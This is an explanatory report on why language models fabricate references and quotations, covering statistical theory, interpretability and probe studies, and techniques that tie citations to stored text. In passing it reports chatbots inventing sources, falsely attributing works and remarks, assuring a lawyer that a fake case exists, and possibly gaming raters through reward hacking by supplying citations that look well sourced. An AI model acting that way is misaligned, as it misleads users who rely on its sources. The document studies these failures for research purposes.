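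An experiment with simple language models suggests that repetition in training can reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. The hallucination rate halved in some cases, but calibration worsened, as expected from Kalai and Vempala's inequality.

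### Whether the argument extends to quotations

Kalai and Vempala discuss references but not quotations, so this paragraph is an inference from their argument. A famous line from a speech may appear in thousands of documents, but many newspaper quotations are remarks made to one reporter and printed in one article. People don't list such remarks on CVs, and few indexes record them. News agency stories appear on many websites, but deduplication may remove most of the copies.

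Quotations may therefore be more like facts about what someone ate for lunch than like references. If half of the quotations in the training text appeared only once, a calibrated model would have to make up nearly half of those it generated.

The bound's assumption that all unseen items are equally likely to be real fits quotations less well, because a politician's known opinions make some remarks more probable than others. Exact wording is much harder to predict, though, and a quotation with the right opinion in the wrong words is still invented or altered. Testing the inference would require counting how often quotations recur in a training set. The inference applies only to answers from memory, so it doesn't explain the Poilievre quotation, which came from a tool that had searched for his remarks.

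### Judging whether an output is valid

Kalai and Vempala's model generates text without a prompt, but people usually get invented references by asking for references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". They did this by comparing generation with the simpler task of judging whether a given output is valid.

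Kalai and colleagues use a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and randomly chosen plausible errors. Any language model can be used to classify them, by counting a statement as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

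To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the model accepts 4% of errors and rejects 16% of valid statements. Its error rate on the mixed test is then 10%.

- Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold. Together, 4% of all possible errors must therefore make up more than 4% of what the model generates.
- The rejected statements account for 16% of real text. If the model is calibrated, about 16% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements are so few compared with errors that nearly all of this output must be false.

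Adding the two gives an error rate of about 20% for generated text. Corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid statements to errors reduce this slightly.

A model can be a poor judge, and so generate errors, if it is badly suited to the task, if a prompt differs greatly from its training text, or if the facts are arbitrary and there is no pattern to learn. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

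Prompts matter for references because they can rule out the works a model can cite most reliably. If someone asks for any important paper in a field, the model can name a famous one. Schwartz needed federal cases in which bankruptcy had paused the deadline in an air travel treaty, so famous cases on other subjects would not have helped. Kalai and Vempala also observe that sentences in ordinary text rarely break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea". A model trained to continue such text therefore tends to complete a list of cases once it has started one.

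In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual dissertation | *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
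| DeepSeek | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT | 2007 |

All three invented titles would suit a researcher in machine learning theory. ChatGPT came closest, with the right university and a year that was off by one, which suggests it had retained part of the record. The dissertation is probably on Kalai's CV and in his university's catalogue, so it seems to be the kind of work Kalai and Vempala expected to appear several times. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's dissertation title wrong. A few mentions may therefore be too few for a model to learn a title, although one question put to three chatbots is only an illustration.

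The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models. Base models tend to be calibrated, but the chatbots had also been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and responding "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that invented answers persist after post-training partly because common tests reward guessing.

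### Whether giving up calibration helps

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They use the term *innovation* for generating statements that are absent from the training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the training data contains only true statements, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate.

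Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true as well. A model that innovates can spread its new statements over many possibilities, nearly all of them false, or concentrate on a few, with no basis for choosing the true ones. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and 5% of a model's output is new, their bound implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new output is false. The result holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

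Das and Srivastava's bound on the false share of new output also doesn't weaken as the training set grows, so more data wouldn't by itself eliminate hallucination. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, with fewer assumptions than the one above, does weaken, which left open the possibility that enough data would. More data can still help if it leads the model to produce new output less often.

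Kalai and Vempala show that a model has little statistical need to produce references to works outside its training data. Das and Srivastava show that if it does so anyway, whether because of limited capacity or a demanding prompt, the new reference will almost certainly be false. Developers can also measure innovation more easily than calibration, since they only need to check whether the output appears in the training data.

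The experiments in the paper are small. Das and Srivastava trained simple models on records of people's birthplaces, degrees and employers, and every new record the models generated was false. They also trained models on about 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But in the review experiment, a hallucination meant a text that judges did not accept as a possible review, which has little to do with whether a claim is true.

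Das and Srivastava suggest fitting retrieval into the same framework by treating the documents that a system can look up as part of its training data. The system can still generate statements that appear in neither those documents nor the original training data, so retrieval alone doesn't guarantee that it will stop hallucinating. Banning new statements would make a model useless for most writing, because people want sentences that nobody has written before. The ban would do little harm if it applied only to references, since readers have almost no use for a reference to a work that appears in no record.

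## Whether a model can tell that a source is invented

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that is bad at judging whether statements are valid must also generate errors. But a model that generates errors may still be good at judging validity. Its parameters could hold enough information to reject an invented reference, even though it generates that reference when someone asks for sources. If so, people could detect many invented references by asking the model the right questions or reading its internal activity, without looking anything up.

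### Direct and indirect questions

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), Adam Kalai and three other researchers tested whether models can tell when they have invented a reference. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked six models for the titles of five existing works on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched for each title in quotation marks on Bing and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists also labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each person's labels matched the Bing results for at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, the lowest rate of the six. The highest rate was 76.7%, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

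The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways.

- **Direct questions** ask whether the work exists. The researchers tried three wordings, one of which also showed the model other titles for comparison. They collected ten answers to each wording and used the share of "yes" answers as the title's score.
- **Indirect questions** ask who wrote the work. The researchers asked three times in separate sessions, then had the same model rate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The average overlap was the title's score.

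The indirect method borrows from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open-ended descriptions. It asks the model in separate sessions who wrote a book. If the model has learned this, one list of authors is much more probable than any other, so the answers agree. If the book doesn't exist, the probability is usually spread over many plausible names, so the answers differ. Asking whether the book exists is less informative because "yes" can be a likely answer for any title that sounds right.

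One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When they asked whether it existed, the model answered "yes". When they asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one answer, and Mark Braverman with three different co-authors in another. These lists share no names, so their overlap is 0. In a further answer, the model named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who did write a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. The model may have formed the title by adding "A Survey" to theirs.

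Agrawal and colleagues measured each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, indirect questions scored 0.878 and the best direct wording scored 0.887. Indirect questions did better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model.

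The indirect method can misclassify a real title as invented. In a random sample of 30 titles that GPT-4 had invented, 26 scored exactly 0. Of 30 real titles, 19 scored a perfect 1, but five scored below 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the work is real but the model hasn't learned who wrote it.

Invented titles that score highly are the more serious failures for false attribution. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times it was asked, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Two of three answers credited an invented title on exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. Indirect questions detect an invented title when the model's answers disagree, so they work least well when one famous person is the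 obvious guess.

Comparing only the first author would weaken the method further. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in references matching a real article, models tended to give the correct first author and invent the rest. Indirect questions could also fail if an invented reference had spread so widely that a model had learned its supposed authors. This seems rare, since the same study found that models seldom reproduced parts of fabricated references already in the literature.

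Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference. They suggested that the problem may come partly from how models generate text, not only from what they have learned. The results support the narrower claim that a model's probabilities often contain signs of invention that a single answer doesn't show. The researchers acknowledged that their method was too resource-intensive for practical use and that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate. Agreement between several different models can also be used to filter out invented references.

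### Familiar names and the Karpathy example

Repeated questions reveal uncertainty only through a model's answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, instead examined the internal activity that leads a model to answer or decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. They identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They traced how features strengthen or suppress one another, then checked the results by turning features up or down.

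They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name about which it had no information, and compared its activity with the same question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism appears to work as follows:

1. Any question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, activates further features that strengthen this push.
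3. A familiar name, such as Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

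They then asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known answer" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper. Batson's name activated none of them, and turning them up led the model to hallucinate.

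The mechanism thus seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, although answering the question requires knowing a particular work. A model can learn a lot about a famous person from interviews and articles by others without learning the titles of that person's works well. This knowledge also helps it make a believable guess. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, so a famous deep learning paper is a natural choice. False attribution may therefore be most likely for people who are famous enough to suppress the default but whose works the model has not learned reliably.

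This explanation applies most directly when a request includes a name. Volokh's request for examples of sexual harassment named no professor, so ChatGPT had to generate Turley's name itself. A well-known law professor's name may have been a more probable continuation than an obscure one's.

The evidence for the mechanism is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They had to change features far beyond their normal range. In one test, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

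### Altering recognition features in other models

Similar features exist in models from other companies. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

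They then looked for features that were active almost exclusively for one of the two groups. They found one that responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another that responded to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. These features responded in all four subjects, so they seem to track familiarity in general rather than facts about a subject such as basketball.

To see whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the smaller Gemma model:

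- Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Removing the "unknown" feature from the model's computation made it decline far less often.
- Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one case, though, it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist and about whom it had previously declined to answer.

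The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity at that point. They show that the features can control whether a model declines, but not how much the features matter in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma, before Google had trained it to decline questions. Post-training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to declining. Later parts of the model normally draw on a name to retrieve facts about it, and the "unknown" feature also reduced how much they did so.

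The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and altering the features changed this only a little. So a model's answer about its own knowledge can be less informative than its internal activity. This may help explain why ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", though nobody examined ChatGPT's internal activity in that case.

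### Probes for invented references

Ferrando's team studied names that appeared in questions. Other researchers have looked for signals in the names and references that a model generates itself. They use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They train it on many examples labelled as real or invented, and it learns which patterns of activity distinguish the two.

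In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Their prompts asked models for long, detailed answers and included about 1,000 requests for text with references and 500 questions about famous court cases. They avoided less famous cases because the models usually declined to discuss them, which is consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' account of familiar names. Claude then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it by whether it found support.

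On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a stronger version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. A method that compares several generated answers, as indirect questioning does, reached only 0.71.

Even the best probes were not accurate enough for practical use. They caught about 70% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones. In an answer with 1,000 names and references, 100 of them invented, such a probe would flag about 70 invented items and 90 real ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

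The probes are also poorly suited to a common type of false attribution, in which real things are falsely linked. Obeso and colleagues designed them to find individual invented items, and they acknowledge that many errors are false links of this kind. In the Karpathy answer, for example, neither his name nor the paper's title would look wrong by itself.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models generate about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. Author lists were wrong more often than titles, journals or years. The researchers then fed references back into one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained separate probes to detect errors in authors, titles, years, publication venues and DOIs. Each probe worked on new topics, but a probe trained on one part of a reference was nearly useless on the others.

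They also identified between 30 and 224 neurons, the model's basic computing units, whose activity was associated with errors in each part of a reference. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching them off raised it to 82.8%, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. The improvement amounts to only a few references, since each test covered about 100. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct author lists to zero, so it may have damaged the model's recall in general rather than strengthened a mechanism specific to false titles.

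Naboulsi (2026) tested whether a general probe for truth would recognise invented citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The probe, trained on about 4,000 true and false statements, separated true from false very well in new statements of the same kind (AUC 0.947). It did no better than chance on citations generated by Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.886 on citations from new questions. A control probe based on how readily the base model produced any citation for a question scored only 0.522, so the successful probe was probably not just detecting difficult questions.

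The table compares how well the probes worked on material like their training examples and on other material. Obeso and colleagues' figures are for the simple probe on Llama 3.3.

| Study | Trained to detect | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Invented names, dates and citations | New answers of the same kind | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Invented names, dates and citations | Solutions to maths problems | 0.86 |
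| Chen and colleagues | Errors in one part of a reference | The same part, new topics | 0.81–0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues | Errors in one part of a reference | Other parts | 0.46–0.59 |
| Naboulsi | Invented citations | Citations from new questions | 0.89 |
| Naboulsi | False general statements | Citations | 0.43 |

Probes for references therefore work on new topics, but often fail on a different kind of error. The maths result is an exception, possibly because Obeso and colleagues trained on a wide mixture of subjects and items, while the probes that failed were trained on a single part of a reference or on short factual statements.

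Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models to detect invented details, then had that model read text generated by the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better. Text from larger models was harder to check, probably because it contained correct facts that the smaller models had not learned.

None of these probe studies tested quotations separately. An invented quotation may be harder to detect because it can contain only ordinary words and a real person's name, with no invented name or title for a probe to find.

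### Error, lie or indifference to truth

People disagree about what to call a model's invention of a source. "Hallucination" suggests that the model misperceived something. The contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen considered the invention a lie after ChatGPT said it had made up a study. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both descriptions in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024).

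Hicks and colleagues used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The researchers argued that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text and that its false statements come from the same process as its true ones. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead, from "hard" bullshit, which involves misleading people about what one is doing. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

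The Karpathy answer fits the description of an error well. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that usually leads it to decline when it lacks information, and a familiar name seems to have suppressed that mechanism by mistake. GPT-4's repeated answer of Hillier and Lieberman also resembles a mix-up between similar titles. "Error" fits less well when a model's answers about a title contradict each other, because the model then has no stable false belief.

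A liar believes that a statement is false and intends someone else to believe it. A successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model has such a belief, because researchers supply the labels that teach the probe what to look for, and the model may never use the pattern the probe finds. Naboulsi concludes only that a signal associated with invented citations can be read in Tülu 3, not that the model knows they are fake.

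Chen and colleagues found that a probe trained on titles gave almost no help in detecting false authors. That result also counts against this reading, because a wholly invented reference has both a false title and false authors, so the probe should have helped if the model had a single internal judgement that a reference was fake. A simple probe could miss a shared signal, however. Obeso and colleagues' probes detected inventions in text from other models, so they may largely measure whether the model processing the text represents it as wrong, rather than whether a model is aware of its own deception.

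The experiments that altered features provide better evidence of something like knowledge, because altering them changed what the models did. But these features seem to register whether a name is familiar, which is much less specific than believing that a reference is fake. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge does not necessarily imply other kinds. None of the experiments measured an intention to deceive. There would be better evidence of lying if a model wrote in its reasoning that a source was invented and then presented the source as real.

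**Indifference.** Naboulsi's other experiments offer some support for this reading. They covered 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects, some of which had no correct citation. In post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the share was only 45%. Models that supply references on request, whether or not they have learned any, seem to behave as Hicks and colleagues describe.

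Naboulsi considered whether this was *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Raters may prefer answers that look well sourced, and checking every source takes a lot of work. A simple program that scored answers only on how their citations looked rated a post-trained model's answer above its base model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because it contained more citations. But Naboulsi did not change the rewards during training, and the models may just have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most for obscure but real works, but it did not.

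The default to decline is evidence that models are not completely indifferent to truth. Familiarity is a crude guide to what a model has learned, but it makes some answers depend on whether the model has relevant information. Hicks and colleagues could reply that responding to familiarity is not the same as caring about truth. Still, their description fits base models better than assistants trained to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport, it answered pickleball. When they asked the assistant which sport he played, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

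## Methods that tie quotations and citations to stored text

Developers can store documents and make a model copy from them or point to them instead of supplying quotations and references from memory. Software can then guarantee that a source is in the collection and that quoted words are verbatim, but none of the methods below guarantees that the source supports the claim.

### GopherCite

In March 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite was a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained to support its answers with quotations. The system sent a user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the results. The model generated up to 64 candidate answers, each with a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. A second model, trained on people's ratings of earlier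 answers, scored the candidates. The system returned the candidate with the highest score, or could abstain if that score was low.

After brief training on good examples, the model quoted new documents perfectly about 75% of the time. For the rest, the team used *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any token that would break a rule. The model put special markers around each quotation, and between them the software blocked any token that departed from the documents.

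Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them of it. The best versions of the system passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. When the system attempted only the 70% of questions on which it scored highest, the figures rose to more than 90% and more than 80%.

Quoting verbatim contributed little by itself. The team also tried the original model without the extra training, giving it a few examples and constraining it to quote verbatim. Only 20.7% of its answers to the explanation questions passed, compared with 42.1% when simple software instead picked the sentences that most resembled the model's answer. Both methods produced verbatim text, so the difference probably came mainly from the choice of passage.

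### Overlap with training text

GopherCite copied from documents that it had just received. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried to get verbatim text from models answering from memory, by adding phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to a question. They measured the effect with the QUIP-Score:

QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences in the answer that occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

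Wikipedia articles score 99.9% against Wikipedia, and random documents from a mixed collection score about 17%. The best prompt raised ChatGPT's average score from 32.8% to 37.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. A prompt that ended with "Here's a direct quote:" raised it only to 33.8%, and the share of correct answers fell from 32.9% to 27.6%. Asking a model for a direct quotation is therefore a poor way to get one if the model has no text to copy from.

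The score can be misleading for single quotations. In the misquotation from 1984, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" became "The real question is, will we be better off?" The longest stretch the two versions share is 24 characters, so none of the altered version's 20 sequences of 25 characters appears in the original, and it would score 0 against a transcript of that sentence. But a 500-character quotation with one wrong letter in the middle would score about 95%. Comparing the whole quotation with the source is a better test of whether it is verbatim.

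In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model answer each question several times. They paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one that shared more text with Wikipedia. Its average overlap score on Natural Questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. In one example, the original model answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The retrained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in wording largely copied from Wikipedia.

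Neither method guarantees anything about a particular answer. Weller and colleagues' index records only whether a sequence occurs somewhere in the corpus, so it can't identify the article a sequence came from. The training also rewards many short fragments as much as one long quotation. The retrained model's answer about Abdul-Jabbar has no quotation marks and cites no source, so a reader can't tell which words the model copied.

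### Citation recall and precision

Other researchers measured whether cited sources support an answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE for this purpose. A system answers questions using passages of 100 words and cites up to three of them after each sentence. A separate model then judges whether the passages imply the sentence. The benchmark has two measures of citation quality:

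- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support it without that one. If a sentence lacks full support, all of its citations count as failures.

Suppose a sentence cites passages A, B and C. B and C support it together but not separately, and A adds nothing. Recall for this sentence is 1 because the cited passages together support it, and precision is two thirds because only two of the three are needed.

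When ChatGPT received five passages before answering questions about Wikipedia topics, its citations scored 73.6% for recall and 72.5% for precision. Gao and colleagues also had it answer from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts (38.3%, compared with 40.4%), but citation recall and precision both fell to 26.7%. Every citation led to a real passage, but most did not support the sentence. On questions from a Reddit forum that needed longer explanations, citations did not fully support about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

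Developers can also have a separate model add the citations. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the citations that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced for its own answers with those that a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model added to the same answers. The smaller model had higher precision (65.9% versus 58.1%) but lower recall (54.8% versus 61.4%).

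These measures don't test whether a quotation is verbatim or whether the passage is true. A system can score almost perfectly by copying the first passage and citing it, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

### Constrained quotation step by step

A system that guarantees verbatim quotations can work as follows:

1. Software splits the stored documents into tokens and indexes the positions at which each token occurs.
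2. The model writes freely until it generates a marker that opens a quotation. At this point the quotation could start anywhere in the documents.
3. Before each new token, the software finds every place where the quotation so far occurs. It allows only the tokens that come next in those places and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model chooses from what remains.
4. The model generates a closing marker and can write freely again. The software may require a minimum length before it allows this marker.
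5. The software looks up where the finished quotation occurs and attaches the document's name and the position. A short phrase may occur in several places, but a long quotation usually has only one match.

Suppose the only stored text is the candidate's 1984 sentence, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?", and the model is about to produce the misquoted version. For simplicity, the table treats each word or punctuation mark as one token.

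| Quotation so far | Model's first choice | Allowed by the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | The | any word in the sentence | the |
| the | real | real | real |
| the real | question | question | question |
| the real question | is | a comma | , |
| the real question, | will | will | will |

The model could close the quotation after any of these tokens. If it continues to the end, the result is "the real question, will we be better off?" The paraphrase "the real question is" can't appear between the markers, because "is" never follows "question" in the transcript. The model can still write outside the markers that the candidate thought this was the real question. The quotation is verbatim but lacks the opening "Isn't", and the software can't judge whether the omission matters.

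The guarantee applies only to text between the special markers. GopherCite's software allowed any token in the claim before the quotation, so the model could have put its own words in ordinary quotation marks there. A developer has to apply the constraint to text in ordinary quotation marks as well, or check that text afterwards.

The location also needs a constraint. GopherCite generated the document's title, and the software only required it to match one of the supplied titles. As Menick and colleagues describe the rule for quotations, the words could come from any of the supplied documents, so a quotation could in principle appear under the wrong document's title. GopherCite reduced this risk by answering questions from one document at a time. Taking the location from the index, as in step 5, removes the risk.

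### Pointers instead of copied words

In a simpler design, software numbers the sentences in the stored documents, the model outputs a number instead of writing the quotation, and the software inserts the matching sentence. For the 1984 debate, the reader would see the whole remark, including "Isn't". The software can reject a number that matches no sentence. However, the model can't select part of a long sentence unless the software divides the text more finely.

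The model can still choose the wrong sentence. To improve the choice, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, scored citations without human labels or a separate judge. They removed the cited sentences from the documents and measured how much less likely the model was to generate the same statement. They then kept only the cited sentences and measured the probability again. The reward is:

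log (probability with only the cited sentences) − log (probability with everything except them)

For example, if the probability is 20% with only the cited sentence and 0.2% without it, the reward is log 100, or about 4.6. A sentence that makes no difference would get a much lower reward.

The researchers started with a model that already cited sentence numbers. For each statement, they generated ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer such citations. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the two steps together raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements.

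The reward measures whether the model relies on a sentence, which isn't quite the same as whether the sentence supports the claim. If the model learned a fact in training, removing a good source may hardly change the probability, so the method may be least useful for well-known facts.

Pointers also work for references. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague or incomplete descriptions of 104 papers and asked for their reference details. The model used ordinary web search in one version and DBLP, a database of computer science papers, in two others. In the first DBLP version, it read the database record and typed out the reference. In the second, it only selected the record, and software exported it directly.

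| | Web search | DBLP, model types reference | DBLP, software exports reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| References with corrupted details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| References with missing details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |

With web search, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, such as "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" with "Manal Abu Hammad". Direct export prevents such changes, but the model can still select the wrong record. When a description matches several papers in DBLP, as "Chaki ieee25" did, Szeider suggests showing the user the candidates.

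### Copying and choosing passages in 2026

Constraints are needed because models don't reliably copy text placed in front of them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested copying on contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings, and found frequent errors. Models sometimes replaced a word partway through with a plausible alternative, or copied correctly but didn't stop where they should have. Many of these errors occurred where the model gave one token only a slightly higher probability than another.

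CopyGen is a tool that predicts when a model should start copying and how much it should copy, then checks each token before accepting it. It raised the share of perfect copies by about 35% in relative terms, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't guarantee exact copying, because the model generates text as usual whenever CopyGen doesn't predict that it should copy. The tests did not include larger commercial models, which may copy better.

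*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which models mark passages within the input text and the software is designed to ensure that every marked passage is a verbatim part of it. This safeguard failed in 0.022% of 255,312 outputs, or about 56. The remaining errors were in the models' choice of passages.

The choice of passage was also the main problem for Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. They had two small open models answer questions and follow each claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim passage from it. They compared three ways of obtaining the passage:

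- They simply instructed the model to quote the document.
- They used constrained decoding.
- They let the model write freely, then had software replace an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document.

The software made the replacement if the two passages shared at least 70% of their distinct words. The misquoted remark from 1984 and the original share eight of ten distinct words, so the software would restore the original.

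The table shows how closely passages from the model Qwen3-8B matched reference passages containing the right evidence. A score of 100 would be a perfect match.

| Questions | Instruction only | Constrained decoding | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, from Wikipedia | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Biomedical | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Expert questions in 32 fields | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

Constrained decoding improved Qwen's scores, but they remained low on two of the three sets. The other model, Gemma 3, did worse on biomedical questions with constrained decoding (20.8) than with instructions alone (28.8). The scores may understate performance, because a passage that supports the claim but differs from the reference counts against the model. But a document's position also seemed to affect whether it was cited, since 81.8% of citations in the biomedical test were to the first two of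 five documents.

### The BibTeX study of April 2026

References are easier to correct than quotations because databases already hold the right details. In their study of search-enabled models, Rao and Callison-Burch also tested how much a database lookup helps. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the paper's title and one or two authors' names and asked for BibTeX, a format many researchers use to manage citations. The researchers graded nine details of each reference, including pages and DOI.

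The models got 83.6% of details right, but only 50.9% of references were correct in every detail. Of the details, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to other works. An author list counted as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the request had already supplied that surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy for authors fell from about 91% to 80%.

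The researchers then gave the models access to *clibib*, a program that fetches records from bibliographic databases. In the single-stage version, the model searched the web for a paper's DOI or URL, passed it to clibib and wrote the reference. In the two-stage version, the model wrote a reference first, and software then fetched the database record. If the two titles were similar enough, the model was given both versions and told to replace its own details with those in the record.

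| Details correct | Web search only | Single-stage lookup | Two-stage lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
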